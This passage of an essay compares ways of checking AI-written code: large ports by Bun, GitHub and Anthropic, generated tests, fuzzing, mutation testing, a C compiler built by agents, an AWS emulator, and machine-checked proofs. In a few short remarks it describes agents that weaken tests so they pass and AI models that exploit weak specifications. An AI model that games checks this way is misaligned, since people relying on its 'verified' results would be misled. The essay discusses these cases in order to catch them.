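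Piirainen, who had used Bun for years, was more worried about how the project was developing. Sumner had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, and in mid-August he was still promising it for the next day. The project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, compared with 441 for React, a widely used library for building web pages. In one month its bot, robobun, made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. At that rate people can't read most of the changes, so the tests have to catch most of the faults.

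Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying in August that most of Bun's pull requests six months earlier came from people prompting Claude. If so, Claude probably wrote some of the tests later used to check its translation. Those tests were older than the Rust code and the Zig version had passed them, so they could still detect a change in behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the original behaviour was correct.

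Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, so preparing the release took about nine times as long as the port. The team also added features in that time, so not all of it went to checking. The announcement's count of over 2,900 fixed issues covers everything since version 1.3, including work from before the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), announced on 4 September, fixed 202 more.

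Version 1.4.1 also introduced new faults, according to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2. One gave two variables the same name when Bun combined a project's files, which stopped projects that used the web framework Elysia from loading. Another made programs hold on to memory they no longer needed while still returning the right answers, so a test that checked only the answers would have passed. Both faults came from changes made after the port, so they are evidence about the pace of development more than about the translation. The team fixed both and added a test for the naming fault.

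The best evidence for the port is its use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which has run on the Rust version since 17 June, two months before the general release. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. Anthropic is again reporting on itself, but a serious fault in such a widely used program would have been hard to hide.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, ported its Copilot runtime to Rust more gradually. The runtime carries out a session with GitHub's coding assistant by sending requests to the AI model and running tools for it. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the port, describes the result in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* as 800,000 lines of production Rust and says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

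The work took 14.5 weeks. Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that agents wrote most of the code while Toub directed them and colleagues reviewed the work. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub said the work took about $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, and estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

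Sumner had translated everything at once, because mixing two languages requires temporary code that may never be removed. GitHub accepted that drawback and replaced one component per pull request, directly in the main codebase, publishing 135 releases along the way, more than one a day. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team made 128 pull requests, used automated tests and human review throughout, and connected the Rust code to the remaining JavaScript through an interface called N-API.

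A test suite is more informative when developers replace one component at a time, because they know where to look first when a test fails. If they also release often, users can report problems the tests missed in each translated component before the next few components depend on it. Users of Bun's stable version, by contrast, received the entire port in one update.

GitHub's reviewers still faced more code than they could study closely. The pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines each, which would take one person 31 hours to review at a careful 200 lines an hour, and Jovanović says that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub therefore relied heavily on its tests, as Bun did. But it also had human review and a steady supply of users, so the port is weaker evidence for the tests alone than it might seem from the figures.

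### Software that has no suite to inherit

Bun and the Copilot runtime each had a working predecessor, which most new software lacks. Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite the existing application acts as a specification. Bun also had tests that its developers had built up over five years. Gergely's newsletter *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an "extremely robust test suite" among the conditions for repeating the port, along with a large budget and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well.

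Even a good test suite from the old system may not be enough to check its replacement. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. But Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live service often depend on quirks that no test covers. The engineers therefore checked the new service against the old one and had agents track down the differences.

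A clinic that asks an agent to build its first appointment system has no old system to compare it with. It can borrow tests for the parts that follow public standards, such as calendar dates or the format of exported files, but not for its own rules, such as whether two doctors may share a room or what happens to a booking when a patient cancels an hour beforehand. Somebody at the clinic has to decide these rules, and somebody other than the agent has to turn them into tests, preferably before any code exists. Some of the rules will change once people try the system, and the tests will have to change too. Writing a suite as thorough as Bun's could easily take longer than the agent needs to write the program.

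## The case for tests that search for failures

Some engineers would rather have a computer generate enormous numbers of inputs, with the aim of breaking the program, than ask the clinic to write such a suite by hand. People can only write tests for cases they have thought of, and many serious faults lie outside those cases.

Rerunning a fixed suite on unchanged code also reveals little new. The one-line leap-year function will pass the tests for 2021 to 2024 however often CI runs them. Luu asks whether running the same test a thousand times or running a thousand different tests is more likely to find a bug in a day.

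### Testing without review at Centaur

That employer was Centaur, which designed processors compatible with Intel's. When Luu left in 2013, it had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. Roughly 800 of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the other 200 reran old ones. Centaur permanently kept any test that had exposed a fault, and running the whole collection took three months. That was too long to wait before committing a change, so engineers first ran a selection that took about ten minutes on the fastest computers the company could buy. One or two people sorted through the new failures and threw out those caused by mistakes in the test generator.

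Hardly anyone at Centaur wrote tests by hand, and engineers reviewed each other's work only when somebody wanted a second opinion on a tricky part. Luu reports that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and guesses that the usual software workflow, which relies on review, ships perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

This took Centaur a lot of labour. It had as many testers as developers, and everyone spent about a tenth of their time in a "freeze", looking for bugs instead of adding features. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort, so it could have put 2.2 times as much work into development if it had not tested at all.

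This is one engineer's recollection of one company, with no bug records to check it against. We also can't separate the effect of generated tests from everything else Centaur did differently. Luu thinks the biggest difference was probably having people who made a career of testing. A processor is also easier to check than most software. An appointment system, for example, has no existing product it must match, but a chip compatible with Intel's has to run existing programs as Intel's chips do, so testers can usually find the right answer for a generated test.

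Luu has often heard this objection, and replies that the method has since worked on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. Others who tried it found bugs immediately. The developers Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell found some in their own code, the major browsers and the HTML specification. These reports are good evidence that generated tests find faults that other methods miss, but weaker evidence that a team can stop reviewing code, because Luu gives no bug counts from before and after a team stopped.

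### How many random inputs are enough

The simplest way to generate tests is to pick inputs at random. The rule "divisible by 4" is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so the chance that 100 random years all miss the fault is (397/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. With 400 random years the chance falls to 5%, and getting it below 1% takes 612. The other faulty rule, "divisible by 4 but not by 100", is wrong for only 1 year in 400, and 100 random years miss it 78% of the time.

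A computer can check 612 years in well under a second, so these odds are not a problem, but random tests can easily miss rarer faults. The C function that adds 1 to a whole number overflows for only one input, the largest. With 32-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a million random tests have roughly 1 chance in 4,300 of including the right one. Good test generators therefore pick extreme values on purpose, such as zero, negative numbers and the largest number that fits.

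Generating test inputs also requires an automated way to decide whether each output is right, called an oracle, because no one can check a million outputs by hand. The techniques below differ mainly in what they use as an oracle.

### Differential testing

If a trusted program already does the same job, a tester can give both programs the same inputs and investigate every difference in their outputs. Python comes with a leap-year function that programmers have relied on for decades, so the comparison takes four lines:

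```python
import calendar
for year in range(1, 10001):
    if is_leap(year) != calendar.isleap(year):
        print(year)
```

For the one-line function, this prints 75 years, starting with 100, 200, 300 and 500. A tester who sees that list will probably guess the missing rule.

When two programs give different results, someone still has to work out which is wrong. A correct leap-year function tested against Excel would differ from it for 1900, which Excel wrongly treats as a leap year. The tester also has to decide which differences matter, since two browsers can draw the same page one pixel apart and both be correct.

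Differential testing can't find a mistake that both programs share. Python's leap-year function and a correct new one return the same answer for 1500, that it was not a leap year, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem to a historian who needs the Julian calendar, in which it was. Code that an agent copied from the trusted program would pass every comparison, even where the original is wrong.

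### Property-based testing

Most new software has no trusted twin, but its specification usually implies rules that must hold for every input. Property-based testing checks such a rule on many generated inputs. Any 400 consecutive years contain 100 multiples of 4. Four of those are century years, and one of the four is a leap year after all, which leaves 100 − 4 + 1 = 97 leap years. The tester writes that down as a rule:

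```python
def check_count(start):
    years = range(start, start + 400)
    assert sum(is_leap(y) for y in years) == 97
```

A testing tool then picks many values for `start`. The one-line function gives 100 leap years from any starting point, so the first check fails. The version that leaves out every century year gives 96 and fails too. When a check fails, most of these tools then look for a simpler input that still fails, which can reduce a thousand-line test file to a few lines that a developer can understand.

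For the clinic, a useful rule might be that no doctor has two appointments at once. The tool would generate long random sequences of bookings, changes and cancellations, including some that no receptionist had thought to try, and check the rule after each step.

The oracle here is the rule, so the rule has to be correct. A person who believed that every fourth year is a leap year would require 100 leap years in every 400 and reject the correct function. A correct rule can also permit wrong answers. If an agent's function gives each year the answer for the following year, it still reports 97 leap years in any 400 consecutive years, but it is wrong for 194 of them. Also requiring every leap year to be divisible by 4 would expose the mistake.

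### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes testers don't know the right output for an input, but they do know how a change in the input should affect the output. Metamorphic testing runs a program on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related in the expected way. For example, a tester who doesn't know anyone's timetable can still check that every slot the clinic's system lists as free for a 30-minute appointment is also free for a 15-minute one.

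The calendar repeats every 400 years, so adding 400 to a year should not change whether it is a leap year. Checking this is nearly useless, because the faulty rules also repeat every 400 years. A much better check is to multiply any year from 1 to 99 by 100, which should also leave the answer unchanged. For example, neither 19 nor 1900 is a leap year, while 20 and 2000 both are. The one-line function fails this check for 75 of the 99 years.

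The table applies these checks to five wrong versions of the function.

| Faulty version | Wrong years in 400 | Leap years counted in 400 | Adding 400 years | Multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 3 | 100 (caught) | missed | caught |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | 96 (caught) | missed | caught |
| Correct rule, but with 200 in place of 400 | 1 | 98 (caught) | missed | caught |
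| Correct rule, applied to the following year | 194 | 97 (missed) | missed | caught |
| Always answers no | 97 | 0 (caught) | missed | missed |

The last row has a counterpart in real software. A program that does nothing gives the same result for every input, so it satisfies many relations between them. The repaired Vendetect, which produced no output, would have passed a test that only checked whether swapping the two projects changed the result. A metamorphic test is therefore safer alongside at least one ordinary test.

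### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing, which Bun's developers used after their port, can find failures even when nobody has specified the correct output. The fuzzer generates inputs and reports any that make the program crash, hang or misuse memory. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which lines or branches each input executes. It saves the inputs that reach new code and modifies them to generate more.

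Suppose an agent writes a leap-year function that looks up century years in a table, and the table only runs from 1600 to 2400:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if year % 100 != 0:
        return True
    return CENTURIES[year]
```

1. The tester supplies 2023 as a starting point. The function returns at the first check.
2. The fuzzer changes digits at random. When it tries 2020, the function gets past the first check and runs code that 2023 never reached, so the fuzzer saves 2020.
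3. Changing 2020 to 2000 reaches the last line, and the fuzzer saves 2000 too.
4. The fuzzer now changes 2000. Of the 18 inputs that differ from it in just one of the first two digits, 14 are missing from the table. The fuzzer soon tries one of them, perhaps 2500, and the function crashes.

Blind guessing would also find this crash fairly quickly, because 91 of the 10,000 four-digit inputs cause it. Guidance matters more when an input must pass several checks to reach the fault. If there are three checks in a row, and a random input passes each one only once in a thousand tries, blind guessing needs about a billion inputs. A fuzzer that can save its progress after each check may need only a few thousand.

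A fuzzer that looks only for crashes can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The one-line function never crashes on a whole number and runs the same line for every year, so the fuzzer could run for a month without reporting anything. Many testers therefore combine a fuzzer with another oracle. The fuzzer chooses the inputs, and the testers compare the outputs with those of a trusted program or check that a rule holds after each run.

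AI has made fuzzers much easier to write. According to Luu, as of June 2026, a fuzzer written by an AI model would find real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, even though it left out basic kinds of input that a person writing in a hurry would have included. When Luu compared fuzzing with asking Codex or Claude to look for bugs, fuzzing usually found the first bug sooner, found more in total and raised fewer false alarms.

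False alarms take time to investigate. Snell once spent a day on bug reports from Anthropic's Mythos model that contained a few real vulnerabilities among many worthless claims. A fuzzer at least supplies the input that caused each failure, so a developer can reproduce it. Luu gets a similar benefit with AI reports by having several independent agents try to reproduce each alleged bug.

### Mutation testing

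Mutation testing searches for weaknesses in the tests. A tool inserts a small fault in the program, such as a changed number or a deleted condition, and runs the test suite. If a test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If every test passes, the suite would probably miss a similar mistake by the programmer. The tool then removes the fault and inserts another.

The correct leap-year rule fits on one line:

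```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Here are five changes that a tool might make to it, with the results from the four tests for 2021 to 2024 and from the larger suite that adds 1900, 2000 and 2100:

| Planted change | Four tests | Seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `and` with `or` | caught | caught |
| Delete everything after `year % 4 == 0` | missed | caught |
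| Delete the exception for 400 | missed | caught |
| Change 400 to 200 | missed | missed |
| Change 400 to 16 | missed | missed, but harmless |

Even the seven tests miss the error in a function that uses 200 in place of 400. It gets 1900, 2000 and 2100 right but wrongly treats 1800 and 2200 as leap years, so adding either of those years to the suite would catch the error. Changing 400 to 16 makes no difference to any answer, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No test can catch a change like that, and working out which undetected changes are harmless can take a person a long time in a large codebase.

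The technique relies on the answers already in the tests, so it needs no new oracle but can't detect that those answers are wrong. It is also poor at finding code that the programmer forgot to write. In the faulty one-line function, changing the 4 to a 5, replacing `==` with `!=`, or changing the 0 to a 1 makes one of the original four tests fail, but the results give no sign that the century rule is missing.

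### A C compiler written by 16 agents

An existing program can serve as the oracle even for a very large new one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used GCC, an established compiler, to find faults in an AI-written compiler of 100,000 lines.

Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Each worked in its own container and claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared repository, so the others would choose a different one. When an agent finished, a script started a new session. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000.

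Carlini wrote none of the compiler, and spent most of the time on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent works to pass the tests it is given, so flawed tests would have led it to solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests after noticing new kinds of mistakes. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, so Carlini introduced continuous integration (CI) with stricter rules to prevent this.

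Running every test took hours, and the agents would have spent their time doing it. Carlini therefore gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so it could recognise regressions, but varied between agents, so together they still covered the whole suite.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including GCC's notoriously hard one. It could build the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also built a version of Linux 6.9 that booted on three processor families.

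An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 reached a 99% pass rate and moved on to smaller open-source programs, but then the agents got stuck on Linux. The kernel combines C features in ways the test suites didn't cover, and it needs nearly all of those combinations to work at once.

### Finding the faulty files in Linux

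A test suite has hundreds of separate failures that agents can divide among themselves. Building Linux was a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. When a kernel fails to start, it is also hard to tell which of its many source files the compiler compiled incorrectly.

Comparing the new compiler's output directly with GCC's would not have helped much, because two correct compilers can translate the same code into different instructions. Carlini instead mixed their output in one kernel:

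1. A script picked most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC.
2. The new compiler handled the remaining files.
3. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
4. If the kernel failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, to narrow down the suspects.

If only one of 1,000 suspect files is at fault, halving the number of suspects each time finds it in about ten builds. Each agent worked with a different random selection, so the agents now found different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

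Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files of a particular pair. Simple halving can miss these. Suppose there are eight files and the kernel fails only if the new compiler compiles both file 2 and file 7. Testing files 1 to 4 and then files 5 to 8 separates the pair, so both kernels work. Carlini used delta debugging for such cases, which starts with a combination that fails and removes files as long as the failure remains. Compiling files 3 and 4 with GCC instead doesn't fix the kernel, so they aren't needed for the failure. The same is true of files 1, 5, 6 and 8, which leaves files 2 and 7.

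GCC was the trusted program in this method, and the oracle was whether the kernel worked. That is a demanding check on the code that runs, but it would miss a mistake in any part of Linux that the test never used. It would also pass code that was correct but slow, and the compiler's code was less efficient with every optimisation turned on than GCC's was with every optimisation turned off.

Carlini reports several other limitations. The compiler's assembler and linker, which produce the final runnable file, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The new compiler's version of that code took more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that part. It couldn't build every project and was not a drop-in replacement for an established compiler. The compiler's Rust code was reasonable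 but far below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one would probably get further. Carlini, who used to test companies' security by breaking into their software, was still uneasy about the experiment, because people can see tests pass and assume the work is finished when it usually isn't.

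### The AWS emulator

The compiler experiment gave an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing services, an idea for a much larger comparison. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, reasons that agents can build a faithful copy of a system if they have a precise specification and a working original to compare it with. AWS had both, because it publishes machine-readable descriptions of its services and was running the real services in its data centres.

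Programs that depend on AWS are awkward to test because each test needs an account, costs money and waits for a distant server. An emulator imitates the services on the developer's machine. Goldberg prompted Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to write tests for the service, correct them until they passed on the real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. After 15 minutes, Kiro returned a passable version of SQS, a message queue service, and Goldberg had it attempt the rest of AWS over a weekend. Turning that into a product took much longer. Amazon released it on 11 November 2026, and Goldberg says that nobody on the team wrote or reviewed any of the code.

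The second step of the prompt protects against an agent's misunderstandings by checking its tests against AWS itself. Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, gives an example from SQS. When one program receives a message, the queue should hide it from other readers until a time limit runs out. An agent that misunderstood this rule would write a wrong test, but the test would fail on the real SQS, and the agent would have to correct it before building anything.

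Each test compares status codes, response contents and error messages as well as whether a request succeeds, according to *AWS Emulator 讓測試更快，但不會替你證明「像 AWS」*, a post by ryanvale (2026) on a Taiwanese developers' forum. Project Vera, a research prototype, similarly runs the same sequences of requests on an AI-written emulator and the real cloud, and sends each mismatch back to the model to fix.

AWS publishes the emulator's scores on these tests. *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (patricet, 2026), an outside developer's AI-assisted account, reports that the emulator passed 56.5% of them at launch and 69.4% five days later. A low overall score may not matter to someone who uses only a few services that the emulator imitates well. In patricet's own trial with a small application, 66 of 72 checks passed, though Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from a written plan, still had problems.

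These tests compare the two systems thoroughly, but only in situations that an agent chose to test. An agent could also make a test pass on the real AWS by weakening it until it checked almost nothing, so what the tests check matters more than how many pass.

About twenty years earlier, Sivasubramanian had used a different kind of imitation to search for failures in Alf, a system that lets many Amazon servers agree on which of them may change a piece of data. Some of Alf's bugs appeared only when events happened in a particular order, which testers could rarely arrange on real machines. The team therefore ran all the servers inside one program with a simulated network, where they could drop messages on purpose and try many orders. This let them remove most of the timing bugs before Alf ran on real servers. Tests on the real servers then found problems that the simulation had not reproduced.

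The same likely applies to the AWS emulator. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) notes documented limits in how the emulator handles permissions, regions and stored data. It doesn't evaluate permissions as AWS does, so a program that lacks permission to read a customer's files could pass every test on a developer's laptop and fail on its first request to the real service.

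## The case for mathematical proof

A C function that adds 1 to an integer overflows on only one input, and a test generator will probably miss that input unless someone has thought to make it try extreme values. Advocates of formal verification want a proof that the program meets its specification on every input, including those nobody thought of. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) argues that proof gives a guarantee rather than just the confidence that comes from testing, and that AI is making proof practical enough to use widely. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and so has an interest in the wider use of proof.

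Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for nearly everyone. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or half a working day per line of C. At that rate, a million-line codebase like OpenAI's would take about 2,300 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to do this work instead, after which people could stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

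Some evidence suggests that small proofs are already quick and cheap. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. One of its functions builds a decoding table from a list of probabilities. The standard supplies three sample tables, enough for three tests. Several AI models instead proved four properties of every table the function can return, including that each decoding step leads to an entry that exists. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the function to make it easier to reason about. The decompressor, which the developer calls a toy, is also ten times slower than the usual one.

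### From specification to accepted proof

Verified code has three parts: a formal specification, the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the proof. Here are the first two parts for the leap-year function, in a language called Dafny:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: nat) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap <==> (year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
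{
  leap := year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 16 == 0);
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification. It requires the answer to be yes exactly when the calendar rule holds, for any whole number from 0 upwards. The code inside the braces uses 16 where the rule has 400, the harmless change that no test could catch. The proof that it is harmless takes three cases:

1. If 4 doesn't divide the year, both the rule and the code give no.
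2. If 4 divides the year but 100 doesn't, both give yes.
3. If 100 divides the year, write the year as 100*k*. The rule gives yes when 400 divides 100*k*, which happens exactly when 4 divides *k*. The code gives yes when 16 divides 100*k*, which happens exactly when 4 divides 25*k*. Since 25*k* is 24*k* + *k*, and 4 always divides 24*k*, this again happens exactly when 4 divides *k*.

Every year falls into one of these cases, so the two agree for all years. If the code were only `year % 4 == 0`, no valid proof would exist, because 1900 would be a counterexample.

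Tools differ in how much of the proof they find by themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) explains that Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, pass the routine steps to an automatic solver and need help only with the hard ones. Lean and Coq, now called Rocq, give the proof writer more control and can express a wider range of arguments, but they take more work.

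It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. If an AI model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Lean's checker, called the kernel, is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can study all of it. Independent kernels in other languages also allow differential testing of the checker itself. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone.

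A file can pass without a complete proof if the tool permits placeholders. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Someone who receives a verified program should rerun the checker, search for these words and for added axioms, and compare the specification with the one agreed.

### What the specification leaves out

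The leap-year specification sets no limit on time or memory, so a function that counts up from year 0 on every call would satisfy it. Dafny's whole numbers have no maximum, but a C version would have to deal with one. The proof also covers only the function, not the code that calls it. If a form shortens 1900 to "00", the function receives 0 and returns yes, which is correct for year 0 under the rule, but 1900 wasn't a leap year.

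For a compressor, an obvious requirement is that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In Lean the statement looks roughly like this, where `.ok data` means that decompression succeeded and gave back the same data:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = .ok data
```

The theorem covers every file that could be compressed, but a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. It also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles damaged or malicious files, because it applies only to files that the compressor produced.

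A longer specification can close some of these gaps, but somebody has to think of each requirement and write it down. De Moura gives the example of encryption software, where a specification can require that the running time never depend on the secret key. Ordinary tests can easily miss violations of that requirement.

### What testers found in verified programs

The best-known early test of whether proofs matter in practice involved C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years, the researchers used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

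One of those compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers but not in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not make the then-current version of CompCert produce wrong code. The bugs it had found in CompCert were in the front end, which had no proof.

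A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in a program that AI wrote and proved. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. By de Moura's account, the AI first wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved the round-trip theorem for every compression level. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the first, was still in progress in February. The theorem applies only to data smaller than a gigabyte, a limit that Claude added because it made the proof easier.

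Senjak (2018) had already proved this kind of theorem for a doctoral thesis, writing a compressor in Coq for Deflate, the format at zlib's core, and proving that decompression recovers the original data. Claude needed very little guidance, though, and had no special training in proof.

In April 2026, a researcher tried to break the result, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which came to more than 105 million runs. It found no memory faults in the program's Lean code, but it did find two serious bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover:

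| Bug | Where it was | Why the proofs didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program by claiming to contain several exabytes of data | The part that reads ZIP archives | Nobody had proved anything about this part |
| A request for an enormous block of memory produced a tiny one, and the program could then write past its end | Lean's runtime, C++ code that supports every Lean program | Every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct |

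The second bug is an overflow like the one in the "add 1" example. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size requested. If that size is the largest number 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was soon under way.

The absence of memory faults, though impressive, is only limited evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean prevents many of these faults by design and an unproved Lean program might also have done well. The fuzzing mostly tested for crashes and memory misuse, whereas the theorem concerns whether the program returns the right data. Anyone adopting a verified program would benefit from finding out which files the proofs cover and fuzzing the rest.

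### How often AI can write both the code and the proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications for *A benchmark for vericoding*, many of them translated by AI from other benchmarks. "Vericoding" is their word for generating code with a proof that it meets its specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in plain English. The model had to write code and a proof for each specification. A script rejected answers that used known tricks such as `sorry`, the proof checker tested the rest, and any error messages went back to the model. For most tasks, it had five attempts.

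| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The headline results in the last column are well above what a user of any one model would have seen. The tools account for only part of the gap between languages. Verus has to deal with the limited size of numbers in real Rust programs, while Dafny's numbers are unlimited, and the sets of tasks also differed. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, made the comparison fairer by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms identically in all three languages.

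These scores are now out of date. On VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, the best result its creators reported in 2025 for writing proofs in one attempt was 4.9%, and the company Harmonic reported 84.7% the same year. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reports that EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services around the model Claude Fable 5, resolved all 189 tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks. Resolving a task can mean proving that a claim is false. EasyProver received the programs ready-made, so its scores measure only how well it writes proofs.

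A harder test by the same researchers used 2,045 programs that an AI had written in Rust and a tool had translated into Lean. These proofs have to deal with overflow, loops and changing data, as proofs about everyday software would. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 claims, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of the claims about edge cases but only 31% of those that set out a function's full contract. Some proofs also take considerable resources, and the hardest in the study used more than 300 agents in a single run.

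Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and asked for all the code and proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, using GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was often still writing proofs when the time ran out. Both models have successors that would probably do better. The unfinished projects tended to lack a few shared facts on which many of the remaining proofs depended, so one missing fact could leave a dozen specifications unproved.

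GPT-5.5's typical submission contained 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof. That ratio is not much better than seL4's 23 to 1, so the saving comes from having a machine write the proof. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one, which still met the specifications because they did not require speed.

### Proving the wrong thing

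"A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes. This is true of proving that code meets its specification, but a proof offers no protection if the specification itself is wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least 0. The checker accepts a function that always returns 0, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

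They also repeated an earlier method of generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. For those programs, Dafny had established basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops, without checking that its answers were right in general. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. That measure may be too harsh, because it didn't count sound requirements written directly into the code, and the original method didn't aim to prove full correctness. The results are still a good reason to ask what was proved whenever someone reports that 99% of programs are "verified".

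Vempaty and colleagues' system accepted only programs that referred to their specifications. Even so, 11.5% of the accepted programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed them on another.

Specialists write faulty specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean tasks with human-written reference specifications. They found apparent errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. An AI trained to satisfy the checker can learn to exploit weak specifications, as Tan found.

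Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification but considers this progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. The specification for the leap-year function is a single line that anyone who knows the calendar can check. To keep larger specifications readable, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always agree. The version of the leap-year function with 16 in place of 400 is a small example.

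De Moura also argues that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck. Ye and colleagues applied this by letting agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or contradicted another, which uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this only works for specifications that demand too much. A specification that demands too little is easier to prove than the right one, so the proof doesn't get stuck. CLEVER's faulty specifications tended to be of this kind.

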